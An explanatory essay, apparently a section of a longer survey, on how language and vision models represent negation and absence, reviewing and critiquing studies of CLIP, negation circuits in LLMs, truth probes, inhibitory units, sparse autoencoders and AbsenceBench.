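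Functions of this kind depend on history. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact duplicate of a person. This "Swampman" has no evolutionary past, so on the classical theory none of his states represents anything. Nicholas Shea agrees that they represent nothing when Swampman is created, but argues that they would acquire content as he learned from success and failure.

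Training gives a language model such a history. The equivalent of Swampman would be a model with randomly generated weights that happened to match a trained model's exactly. The two models would have the same similarity geometry, but on Shea's view only the trained model's activations would have content. People who find that implausible have a reason to reject the historical account, but they would need another way to explain error.

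Williams uses this approach to ask what a language model's training rewards. Initial training rewards predicting the next token in existing text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would correctly predict what most people write, even though the answer was false. Many models are then trained further, using a second network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to reward the kind they prefer. Williams argues that this stage can give the model the task of tracking the truth, because the raters judge answers for honesty and helpfulness.

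That conclusion seems too quick. Raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would also prefer "Warsaw", so the reward depends on what raters believe. Training on tasks with an independent check, such as code that has to run correctly, would better support the claim that success depends on the facts.

### Correspondences that a model exploits

Williams keeps the idea that structure matters to content. He considers a family of theories in which a structure inside a system represents one outside it if the system exploits the match between them. The standard example is place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for adjacent places tend to be active together, and in several models of navigation the rat uses these connections to plan routes.

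Exploiting a correspondence requires two things. First, later processing must respond to the relations inside the system. If neurons differed slightly in colour, their colours might happen to mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. Second, the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the ones in the world. Distances between a frog's brain states might by chance mirror distances between asteroids, but a closer match wouldn't help the frog catch more flies.

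Some evidence suggests that language models meet the first condition. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that models name capitals partly by adding a vector to the activation for the country. The vector that changed "Poland" into "Warsaw" also changed "China" into "Beijing", although the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. This suggests that processing depends on certain vector differences between activations, but it doesn't show that processing depends on distance in general.

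The second condition is harder to test, because language has a structure of its own. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that similarities between a model's activations for colour words modestly matched similarities between the colours. But the way people use words like "turquoise" and "navy" also reflects those similarities, so the model might be exploiting only a match with word use, not with the colours.

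Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to a test by moving models' activations for cities towards or away from the positions that matched the cities' true coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming a city's country, while moving them towards those positions helped slightly. Williams points out that the study didn't compare this with the effect of disrupting the activations' match to word statistics. The models had also learned only to predict text, so on his account their success should be measured by how probable their answers were rather than whether those answers were true.

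Testing whether a layer's geometry reflects the world or the text requires cases where the two differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the actual capital. Williams proposes adjusting the geometry to fit either the real capitals or the common pairings, and checking which adjustment improves the model's predictions more. Even a model trained only on text might do better with the real capitals, if it first computed the facts and then adjusted its output to match what the writer of the text would say.

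The test would be informative, but a sceptic could explain either result. The most common next word after "the capital of Australia is" is presumably "Canberra", so a result that matches the real capitals also matches a more detailed statistic. The more of these details the sceptic includes, the less the two hypotheses differ.

The small network that learned the compass directions between American cities is a clearer case. Its training rewarded true directions, its map did not come from co-occurrences between cities, and most of its accuracy depended on that map. A stricter test would distort the map gradually and check whether the answers got worse as the distortion increased. Even so, flipping the map from east to west would leave its distances unchanged, and only the later weights determine which end the network treats as west.

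## How negation appears in activation space

A statement and its negation are about the same things but can't both be true. A space that places related texts close together will therefore tend to put "the tea is hot" near "the tea is not hot", so the difference between them has to show up in some way other than a large distance. It could be represented as an opposite vector, which is how people often picture it, or as an antonym, the complement of a category, or a marker that the text contains "not".

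Suppose an activation has three coordinates: how much a text is about temperature, how warm the thing it describes is, and whether the text contains "not". Let the activation for "hot" be (3, 1, 0).

| What "not hot" might be | Vector | Cosine with "hot" |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite vector | (−3, −1, 0) | −1 |
| An antonym, "cold" | (3, −1, 0) | 0.80 |
| "Hot" plus a marker for "not" | (3, 1, 1) | 0.95 |
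| The complement, everything that isn't hot | No single point | Varies |

A network could represent "not hot" in several ways. The vector opposite to "hot" reverses everything, including the fact that the text concerns temperature, so it may not match any text. The vector for "cold" reverses only the warmth. A negation marker records that "not" occurred, and later layers have to compute its effect. The complement of "hot" includes lukewarm tea, ice and, on a strict reading, things without a temperature, such as the number seven. A unit that responds to a missing concept differs from all of these because the input needn't contain any word for negation.

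### Why antonyms are close together

Models that learn from context give similar vectors to words with similar neighbours, and antonyms have very similar neighbours. "Hot" and "cold" both occur with "water", "weather" and "drink", and either can usually replace the other without making a sentence ungrammatical. Suppose their co-occurrence scores with "water", "weather", "drink", "oven" and "snow" are (3, 3, 3, 2, 0) for "hot" and (3, 3, 3, 0, 2) for "cold". The cosine between these vectors is 27/31, or about 0.87, even though the scores for "oven" and "snow" clearly distinguish the two words.

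Real word vectors also place opposites close together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić et al., 2016) lists the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, which include "cheaper" and "inexpensive" alongside "pricey" and "costly". A high cosine therefore doesn't show whether two words are synonyms or antonyms, and we shouldn't expect opposites to have negative cosines.

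Any two different vectors become exact opposites if we subtract their average from each. This is as true of "cat" and "Tuesday" as of "hot" and "cold", so it doesn't show that two words have opposite meanings. A more informative test is whether the direction from "cold" to "hot" also puts "freezing", "lukewarm" and "boiling" in the right order, because we didn't use those words to define the direction.

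### Can one vector stand for "not a cat"?

Everything outside a category raises a different problem, because its members may have nothing in common. CLIP-style models, which match images with captions, represent each image and each caption as a single vector of length 1. The score for a pair is the dot product of its two vectors. In *SpaceVLM*, Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025) claim that no single vector can represent a negation such as "not a cat" in this kind of space.

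A vector can't be close to many mutually perpendicular directions at once. Its squared cosines with m such directions add up to at most 1. If every cosine is at least s, where s is positive, then ms² ≤ 1, so s is at most 1/√m. With 100 mutually perpendicular concepts, for example, a vector can't have a cosine above 0.1 with all of them. "Not a cat" therefore can't be close to dogs, apples, bridges and everything else in the way that "cat" is close to cats.

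The proof, which the paper gives as a sketch, goes from there to the stronger claim:

1. Suppose a vector n gives every cat image a score of at most β and every other image a score of at least β + δ, where the margin δ is positive.
2. Choose m images without cats whose vectors are almost perpendicular to each other. Then β + δ can't be much more than 1/√m.
3. As m grows, 1/√m approaches zero, so β + δ can't be positive.
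4. This contradicts the assumption that δ is positive.

The last step follows only if the threshold β is zero or more, which is not part of the claim. Suppose a "cat" vector gives every cat image a score of at least 0.3 and every other image at most 0.2. The reversed vector gives cat images at most −0.3 and other images at least −0.2. Now β is −0.3 and δ is 0.1, so their sum is negative, as step 3 requires, and the reversed vector still separates the images perfectly. Whenever a vector can pick out cats by a threshold, its opposite can pick out everything else.

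Step 3 also needs arbitrarily many images that are almost perpendicular to each other. If every pair of images has cosine γ, the limit in step 2 levels off at √γ as the number of images grows, instead of falling to zero. For images in a narrow cone with pairwise cosines of 0.5, it would level off at 0.71, which rules out very little.

The argument does rule out a "not a cat" vector with a high positive score for every suitable image. This matters when a model chooses between captions. For a photograph of a dog, the reversed "a cat" vector might score −0.2 while the false caption "a cat" scores 0.2, so the model would choose the false caption. Adding 0.5 to the negated caption's scores would fix this example, but CLIP's scoring has no such constant. If all image vectors share a component, adding some of it to the caption's vector has much the same effect. The constant makes no difference when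 ranking images for one query, so the reversed vector is enough for that task.

A single vector can't represent every logical condition. Suppose an image's score is the dot product of its activation with a vector, and a cat adds one fixed amount to the score while a dog adds another. The scores of a cat-only image and a dog-only image then have the same sum as the scores of an image with both animals and an image with neither. The first two images can't both outscore the last two, so no vector can pick out the images with exactly one of the two animals. The dog vector minus the cat vector can, however, pick out images with a dog but not a cat.

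*SpaceVLM*'s method is close to that subtraction. A small language model splits the caption into an affirmed part and a negated part, and CLIP encodes each as an ordinary caption. The method then draws a region around each vector and finds the middle of the part of the first region that lies outside the second. If the two vectors have a cosine of 0.8 and the regions extend to a cosine of 0.9, the result is about 1.16 times the affirmed vector minus 0.21 times the negated one. The paper's main equation has a plus sign here, but its pseudocode subtracts, as the geometry requires. The method scores images with this one vector, so its success is evidence against the claim that motivated it. On one set of multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is a negated caption, it raised CLIP's accuracy from 3.0% to 84.2%.

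### Image-text models and the word "no"

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a set of 79,000 examples. In one task, a model picks the right caption for an image from four options, such as "This image includes a dog" or "This image does not include a cat". On the VOC2007 image collection, CLIP got 82% right when the correct caption was affirmative and 3% when it was negative, although guessing would get 25%. It did worse than chance because it tended to pick captions that mention what is in the picture. For a photograph of a dog, it would tend to pick the false caption "This image does not include a dog" over the true caption "This image does not include a cat".

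Models with seven times as many parameters did no better. When Alhamoud and colleagues plotted the vectors for captions such as "a dog" and "not a dog" along their top principal components, the two groups overlapped. ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on negated captions, separated the groups but put negated captions about different objects in almost the same place, in effect marking that a caption was negated without distinguishing what it negated.

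Fine-tuning CLIP on millions of synthetic negated captions helped somewhat. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the COCO image collection rose from 39.2% to 54.4%. On searches with negated queries, the share with a correct image in the top five rose from 48.0% to 57.8% with one of the new data sets. But fine-tuning on the original captions, without the added negations, raised that share to 54.5%, so most of the improvement in search had little to do with negation.

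A feature can explain little of the variance in activations and still be easy to read from them, so an overlap in a plot of principal components doesn't show that the information is missing. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) tests for negation with a linear classifier, trained on the text encoder's activations for 4,000 captions and a negated version of each written by a language model. At layer 4, the classifier distinguished original captions from negated ones with at least 99% accuracy in all three CLIP models tested. This establishes that the encoder has a marker for negation, but not that it works out what the negation excludes.

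The negation marker alone could not produce correct searches if the encoder only added it to the final caption vector. An image's dot product with "cat" plus a fixed marker is its score for "cat" plus its score for the marker. The marker score for a given image is the same whichever concept the query negates, so it can't lower the scores of cat images for one query and umbrella images for another, and the marker's effect has to depend on the concept.

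To let the encoder do this, Sammani and colleagues pushed its activations along the classifier's direction at every layer, so that later layers could respond to the change. They tested the method on 900 short queries, with a larger model judging whether each retrieved image fitted the query and left out the excluded item. The share of queries whose top result passed rose from 44.9% to 54.3%, compared with 53.1% for a model fine-tuned on 12 million examples. With two smaller judges, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher, so the methods are about equal on this measure. They used judges because the usual scoring accepts only one image per caption, even when many others also show, say, a kitchen with no people.

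### A consistent shift that barely changes the ranking

In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared how CLIP encodes "not" with how much negation changes its image rankings. For many objects X, they subtracted CLIP's vector for "X" from its vector for "not X". The differences pointed in fairly similar directions, with a cosine of 0.62, and tended to favour images without the object. Yet the queries "a X" and "no X" produced almost identical image rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Given one image with the object and one without, CLIP scored the one without it higher for "no X" only 11.2% of the time.

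They explain this by splitting a query's vector into a part that lies along the vectors for its concepts and a residual perpendicular to them. For example, suppose "no cat" is 0.9 times the cat vector plus 0.4 times a residual r. A cat image scores 0.30 for "cat" and 0 for r, and a dog image scores 0.20 and 0.05. The cat image then gets 0.27 in total and the dog image 0.20, although the dog image scores higher on the residual. Amplifying the residual enough would rank the dog image first. In CLIP, amplification raised the success rate for "no X" from about 12% to 66%. It didn't help with queries such as "neither umbrella nor person", because their residual gave higher scores to images containing the excluded things.

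Alshehri and colleagues blame the scoring rule more than the encoder, because five versions of CLIP fine-tuned by other researchers scored between 9.3% and 19.0% on "no X", while a simple calculation outside the model scored 88.7%. The calculation converts CLIP's score for "a X" to a probability p and ranks images by 1 − p.

In that comparison, ranking by 1 − p gives the same order as ranking by the original score from lowest to highest, which is also the order the reversed "a X" vector would give. The ordinary dot product could therefore do as well if the text encoder produced that reversed vector for "no X". For a single negated concept, the problem is the vector the encoder produces, and the experiments show that training it to produce a better one has been hard. The scoring rule is a more plausible cause when a condition needs more than a weighted sum or when captions with different thresholds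 compete.

### Wrong answers from models that respond to "not"

Later layers of a language model can combine "not" with the words it applies to, so the model doesn't have to express a negation in one comparison. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied 648 prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", each paired with a version without the negation. A model counted as correct if it scored the right next word above the word that would be right for the other version. Six open models got between 92% and 97% of the positive prompts right, but only 45% to 58% of the negative ones.

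They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which adding the negation shifts the scores in the right direction by any amount. Suppose "bird" beats "fish" by 5 points after "An animal that can fly is a" and by 1 point after "An animal that cannot fly is a". The model is sensitive to the negation, but its second answer is still wrong. Sensitivity was above 95% in every model, so "not" nearly always had an effect, but the effect was often too small to correct the answer.

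Attention in the later layers was part of the reason. When Zhou and colleagues restricted it so that the last word of the prompt could attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no useful information, accuracy on negative prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are probably a little high, because they come from whichever starting layer gave the best result on the same prompts. Zhou and colleagues think that the late layers follow a shortcut, promoting words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian". In one model with saved checkpoints, accuracy on negative prompts fell sharply early in training and then partly recovered, which suggests that the model learned the shortcut first.

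### Constructing an alternative or suppressing the original

As with image captions, the effect of "not" has to depend on what the prompt excludes. Adding a fixed vector for "not" would promote the same words whether the prompt excluded gas or something else. Zhou and colleagues compared two ways a model could handle "not gas". In suppression, the model promotes everything that fits the rest of the prompt, then demotes words related to gas. In construction, it builds a representation of "not gas" that promotes words such as "solid".

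In Llama 3.1 8B, they traced the following steps:

1. Early attention layers copy information about "not" to the position of the negated phrase. By layer 4, a linear method can tell negated phrases from others almost perfectly.
2. Attention around layer 14 carries information from that phrase to the end of the prompt. Blocking it there causes a sharp drop in accuracy.
3. Later MLPs promote the answer.

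The researchers multiplied the attention outputs of the middle layers by the model's output matrix to see which words those outputs would promote or suppress. When the prompt excluded gases, the output promoted "solid", and when it excluded places near the ocean, the output promoted "inland". Another language model then checked the ten most promoted words for any related to "not Y", where Y is the excluded concept, and the ten most suppressed words for any related to Y. It found a promoted match in at least one layer for over 80% of the examples, and a suppressed match for over 30%. The researchers conclude that models use both mechanisms but rely more on constructing "not Y" than on suppressing Y.

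The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia". With ten words from each of several layers, a chance match is more likely for the larger category. The interventions at layer 14 show that something there affects the answer, but they don't separate the two mechanisms either.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) reached a somewhat different conclusion in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*. They asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Among commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%. Some of these repetitions may be guesses about what the user meant, since people rarely ask negated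 questions like these. Models repeated answers more often when they had been more confident of them.

When models changed an answer, the new one almost always belonged to the right category, such as another city. In Gemma 3 12B, the researchers compared the activations at the end of each pair of prompts and found that negation moved them in much the same direction each time. At layer 22, the average cosine between an individual shift and the mean shift was 0.85. Subtracting the mean shift at a slightly later layer brought back the original answer in up to 49% of cases. The shift is therefore a marker that the rest of the network uses, and it affects what happens next in three ways:

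- Some attention heads attend less to words such as "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other heads attend more to words such as "the capital of", which promotes cities in general.
- Some MLP neurons promote a particular city, such as "Paris".

Yoon and colleagues then looked for a subspace in which changing the activation switches the category of the answer, and another in which it switches between answers of the same category. Negation left activations in the first subspace mostly unchanged. In the second, it moved them in a similar direction for all questions of one category, even when the original answers differed, and that direction favoured the model's most common answer to negated questions. When the original answer was already that most common answer, the model changed it only 34% of the time, compared with 53% for other answers.

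Default answers can be mistaken for evidence of construction. If a model suggests "Paris" whenever it has to avoid another capital, "Paris" will look like a representation of "not Madrid" even though the answer doesn't depend on Madrid. Some of the words that Zhou and colleagues found might also be default answers. One could check by keeping the category fixed and changing only what the prompt excludes. A representation of "not gas" should differ from one of "not solid", while a default answer would stay the same.

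Yoon and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to weak suppression. In successful cases, one attention head reduced its attention to the answer-bearing words from 36% to 9%, but in failures only from 38% to 17%. However, their interventions suggest that promoting an alternative matters more. Among prompts where the model had repeated its answer, removing the selected heads' contribution from the answer-bearing words left 95% of answers unchanged, while doubling negation's effect on the selected MLP neurons left only 59% unchanged. They propose training the model to shift its preferences further when it was more confident of the original answer. This raised the share of changed answers from 58% to 97% on the kind of question used in training and from 47% to 85% on other kinds.

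### Truth directions and negated statements

A related line of work asks whether a model represents statements as true or false. Early studies trained linear probes on labelled statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes trained on affirmative statements often failed on their negations. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed an explanation in *Truth Is Universal*. They modelled the activation for a statement as

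average activation for the topic + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a truth direction whose sign depends on whether the statement contains a negation.

| Statement | Coordinate along t_G (τ) | Coordinate along t_P (τp) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
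| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |

The two coordinates always agree on affirmative statements, so training a probe only on those doesn't determine which coordinate tracks truth. If the two directions are perpendicular and equally long, the probe might weight them equally and score both negated statements 0. If t_P is twice as long as t_G, a probe along their sum will classify true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Training on both affirmative and negated statements solves the problem, because only t_G separates true from false in all four rows.

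In this model, negating a statement reflects it along the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. The second coordinate is 1 whenever the statement would be true without its "not", so it is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". It may represent only a familiar association between Paris and France, which would survive the negation.

Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional pattern in several families of models, but it may not hold for all models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao et al., 2025) found that truth directions stayed consistent in only some models when statements were negated or otherwise transformed, and that more capable models were more consistent. A truth direction also requires whole statements. "Not hot" is neither true nor false by itself, so the two-dimensional pattern doesn't show where a negated adjective should lie.

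### Negated adjectives in people

In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (2024), Zuanazzi and colleagues studied how people process negated adjectives. Participants rated the meaning of phrases such as "not good" and "really good" on a scale. They first treated a negated adjective much like the plain one, then moved towards the opposite meaning without fully reaching it. The researchers also trained classifiers to recognise the adjectives from the magnetic fields produced by participants' brain activity. The classifiers still recognised the original adjective in negated phrases, though less accurately than in phrases without "not". If "not" had inverted the representation, the brain's response to "not bad" should have resembled its response to "good".

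Zhou and colleagues cite this study as part of the neuroscience evidence for construction. It seems to fit suppression better, because a weaker version of "bad" isn't a new representation of "good". Zuanazzi and colleagues also interpreted it as suppression. Yoon and colleagues draw on older studies in which people retrieve the original meaning first and use it to work out what to exclude. These findings are compatible, because a reader could keep a weakened "bad" in mind while working out what "not bad" implies.

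The participants understood the phrases even though the measured pattern for a negated adjective still resembled the pattern for the adjective alone. A high similarity between "hot" and "not hot" inside a network therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores "not". CLIP's vectors are a clearer failure because the similarity score is the model's final output, so no later layer can use a small difference between the vectors.

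## How a network represents that something is absent

A photograph without a dog contains nothing that marks the dog's absence, and a text can leave something out without using the word "not". Such an absence can still affect a network's activations. Its effect is easy to confuse with the effects of other things, and the best way to tell them apart is to add the missing thing and see how the activations change.

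| Case | Illustration | Effect of adding the missing thing |
|---|---|---|
| A feature is merely inactive | A "snow" feature is at 0 in a text about tax | The activation rises |
| A concept inhibits a unit | A unit for one dog breed weakens when another breed's snout appears | The activation falls |
| A unit responds because something expected is missing | A unit stays active from an opening bracket until the closing one | The activation falls, but only where the thing was expected |
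| A feature responds to words for absence | A "without" feature is active in "a street without cars" | None, as long as the word "without" remains |

A possible example of the last case comes from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. One of about 262,000 features for layer 16 of Google's Gemma 3 27B was labeled "negation or absence" by another language model. The feature is active on only 0.023% of tokens, or about one in 4,300. The word "not" alone is much more common in English, so the feature can't respond to every negation. Neuronpedia lists no example texts for it, so the label is hard to check. Even if the label is accurate, it shows only that the text mentions an absence.

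### Inhibition by a missing concept

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define the second case precisely. Let x be the rest of the input, and let C be 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it isn't. A unit with activation f encodes the absence of the concept in the context of x if

f(x, C = 1) < f(x, C = 0).

A network can represent a concept's absence with a unit that receives a negative weight from another unit that detects the concept, plus a positive input that keeps it active when the concept is missing. The simplest example is a unit that computes ReLU(a − b), where a and b indicate whether two concepts are present.

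| a | b | a − b | ReLU(a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a and b are each either 0 or 1, the unit outputs 1 only when a is 1 and b is 0. It therefore encodes "a and not b" rather than the absence of b alone. If a constant 1 replaces a, the unit computes ReLU(1 − b) and is active unless b is present. If a instead indicates that the network predicts b, the same circuit covers the third case in the first table.

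Hesse and colleagues extend the definition from single units to directions in activation space, where a direction v encodes a concept's absence if adding the concept lowers the dot product of v with the activation. This definition is so broad that it counts negative interference between unrelated features as encoded absence, even if the network gains nothing from the interference. Showing that the network uses an absence requires evidence that the inhibition helps with the task.

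### Why standard methods miss it

Attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to an output. For the value a − b, a simple method multiplies each input by its weight. When a is 1 and b is 0, a gets a score of 1. The concept b gets −1 × 0, which is 0, even though its absence matters to the output.

Activation maximisation searches for the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. For a unit that computes ReLU(a − b), those inputs contain a and lack b, so the unit looks like an ordinary detector for a.

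Hesse and colleagues adapt both methods. Non-target attribution calculates the scores for one class on images of other classes, where the inhibiting concept is more likely to appear. If b is 1, for example, b now gets a score of −1. Visualisation by minimisation searches for inputs that minimise the value before the ReLU. The value after the ReLU would be less useful because it is 0 in three of the four rows of the table, whereas the value before it is −1 only when a = 0 and b = 1.

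They first tested these methods on a small network with hand-set weights, so the correct explanation was known. The network imitates a model of motion detection in flies. One output subtracts right-to-left motion from left-to-right motion, and the other averages the two. The standard methods explained the averaging output correctly, but for the subtracting output they showed only left-to-right motion. Both adapted methods showed that right-to-left motion inhibited the subtracting output.

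A second small network learned to report whether an image contained a green pixel. Its output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from a channel for red and blue and a negative weight from a channel for green. This is the "a and not b" construction, so training can produce such units without anyone designing them.

### Image classifiers

Hesse and colleagues studied larger networks trained on ImageNet. A channel in these networks applies one set of weights at every position in the image. For each channel, they took the 100 images that activated it most strongly and pasted a small patch from another image into a corner of each. The table gives the average activation over channels.

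| Inserted patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating for the channel | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating for the channel | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches significantly inhibited all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer.

Some of this drop is inevitable because the method averages a channel's values over the whole image. A patch chosen for its very low values will lower that average even if the channel responds to the rest of the image as before. Larger patches also pushed the averages below zero, so the measurement must include negative values that a ReLU would remove.

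The effect on predictions is better evidence. For each image that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, the researchers found the most important channel and pasted the eight patches that activated it least along the image's border. The predicted class changed 84% of the time, compared with 8% for random patches. However, the patches could have changed the prediction by adding evidence for another class. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising, the prediction changed 8.2% of the time with the least activating patches and 3.5% with random ones. Inhibition therefore affects the network's decisions, but most of the changes in the first test needed some activations to rise.

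Channels that detected parts of one class often seemed to be inhibited by parts of similar classes. For example, patches showing Leonbergers, another breed of dog, inhibited a channel that was important for recognising Border Collies. This would help separate classes that share most of their features. The evidence is a set of examples. The researchers picked three of the eight least activating patches by hand for these, and the full sets were more mixed.

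An earlier method by Mu and Andreas described neurons with logical formulas that could include "not". When Hesse and colleagues inserted patches of the negated concepts, activations fell no more than with random patches. A neuron can fail to respond to a concept without being inhibited by it, which is the difference between the first two cases.

### When a model relies on a missing patch

A network can also use the absence of a feature as a misleading shortcut. In a widely used collection of skin-lesion images, benign lesions often appear next to colourful patches. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this pattern by adding a patch to every benign image and no malignant one, then trained a network to distinguish benign from malignant lesions.

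An existing correction penalises attribution of the "benign" output to the patch, but the network can still use the patch's absence as evidence of malignancy. Hesse and colleagues therefore also penalised non-target attribution, which here means attribution of the "malignant" output to the patch in benign images.

| Training | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches on malignant images only |
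|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty for presence | 77% | 41% |
| Penalties for presence and absence | 81% | 59% |

Hesse and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their method removed the bias. On images without patches, the corrected network matched the 81% scored by a network trained on unbiased images. But it recognised only 43% of malignant images when they had patches, compared with 88% when they did not. The older correction had reached 17% with patches. The researchers also chose the strength of the penalty by its results on unbiased data, which someone with only biased data could not do.

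### "Elsewhere" concepts

An object can also be present in an image but absent from a particular position. Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2026) trained an SAE on DINOv2, an image model that learned without labels and keeps a separate activation for each small patch of the image. The SAE's dictionary had 32,000 vectors, which they call concepts, and the SAE used about eight for each activation.

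Fel and colleagues found that, for many ImageNet classes, the dictionary vectors that mattered most for classification included an "Elsewhere" concept, which was active across much of the image but not on the object itself. When they masked the object, the concept became inactive in the rest of the image too, so it wasn't just a background detector. They call this object negation, meaning that the object is in the image but this position is not part of it.

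This concept again has the form "a and not b", where a means that there is a rabbit somewhere in the image and b means that there is one at this position. It can be active only away from the rabbit in an image that has one, so its activity is evidence that the image contains a rabbit.

Fel and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that DINOv2 spreads evidence about the object to the surrounding positions. Attention would then copy "rabbit" to the background without negating anything. The concept might be inactive on the object because the SAE, if it can use only about eight vectors there, uses them for ears and fur instead. One could check this by measuring, before the SAE selects its vectors, whether the activation's component along the "Elsewhere" direction also drops on the object.

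### Two-sided features in sparse autoencoders

The SAE for DINOv2, like most SAEs, allows only coefficients of zero or more. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) argues that this restriction is a poor match for features with two opposite sides, such as male and female. If a network represents "man" as 2d and "woman" as −2d, a single dictionary vector d can reconstruct the first but not the second, which would need a coefficient of −2. The SAE must then either learn a second vector, −d, or lose one side of the feature.

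Fel and colleagues found pairs of nearly opposite vectors in their dictionary and interpreted many of them as the two ends of one axis. A cosine near −1 alone doesn't establish this, because unrelated features also pointed in opposite directions in the toy models of superposition.

A standard TopK SAE keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. AbsTopK instead keeps the k coefficients furthest from zero, along with their signs. With coefficients of 3, 1 and −2 and k = 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −2. In one example, a single AbsTopK feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

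Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with TopK and another non-negative SAE on two layers each of four language models. AbsTopK usually reconstructed the activations more accurately. It was also better in all eight layers at removing misleading associations, such as the one between gender and profession. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, for example, it scored 0.35 and TopK scored 0.26. AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of 48 comparisons, covering six tests in each of the eight layers, and tied in one, so Zhu and colleagues exaggerate when they claim it did better on every task.

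Steering that layer with AbsTopK raised the model's score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for TopK. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and to 75.2 with TopK. The differences between the two methods are modest, and AbsTopK should have some advantage because the SAEs compared had dictionaries of equal size, and a dictionary with signed coefficients can match a non-negative one twice as large.

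### Does a negative value mean absence?

Zhu and colleagues write that AbsTopK features can encode a concept's "negation or semantic opposition", but negation and opposition are different. If a feature's value is 2 for "man" and −2 for "woman", it should be near 0 for a sentence about rocks, which mentions neither. A negative value therefore represents the opposite of "man" rather than its absence.

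A negative value can also mean absence, depending on where zero is. Suppose a feature adds 1 to an activation when it is present and 0 when it is absent, and it is present in 80% of inputs, so its average value is 0.8. An SAE adds a constant vector to every reconstruction. If that vector includes the average, the remaining values are 0.2 when the feature is present and −0.8 when it is absent. The negative value then represents the feature's absence, even though the feature has no opposite.

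Testing whether an axis runs between two opposite concepts or from a concept's presence to its absence requires inputs with the concept, with its opposite and with neither. If inputs with neither fall near the middle, the axis runs between opposites. If they fall at the negative end along with the opposite, that end represents the concept's absence. Comparing only "man" and "woman" can't settle this. The sign of a unit's value doesn't reliably mark presence either. Hesse and colleagues point out that a unit followed by a symmetric function could represent presence with negative values and absence with positive ones.

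### Finding omissions in a text

In all these examples, training had fixed which missing thing mattered. To find an omission in a new document, a model must work out from the context what should be there. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this. Language models received an original poem, number sequence or GitHub code change, along with a copy that had about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and had to list the missing items.

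The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71.2, on a scale that penalises both missed items and wrongly listed ones. No model scored above 40 on the code changes. When the researchers inserted extra lines into poems or code instead of removing lines, the three models they tested all scored at least 86.

Fu and colleagues suggest that attention is the cause, because an attention head weights tokens by how well their keys match its query, and a deleted line leaves no token to match. In support of this, putting a "missing line" placeholder at each gap raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 66.9 to 83.3. But the placeholder also shows where the gaps are, which would make the task easier for any reader. The missing lines are still in the original text, so a model could find them by checking each original line for a counterpart in the copy.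 This is another case of "a and not b", and it requires a systematic search more than a special way to represent a gap.

These scores are from models that are now well over a year old, and the benchmark's website, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists no newer ones. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a collection of benchmark results, has a May 2026 entry for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet using a pipeline that writes code. The entry lists scores of 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers, but only 44.7 on code changes. Wizwand is a secondary source, but the first two scores are plausible because a short program can compare two texts line by line.

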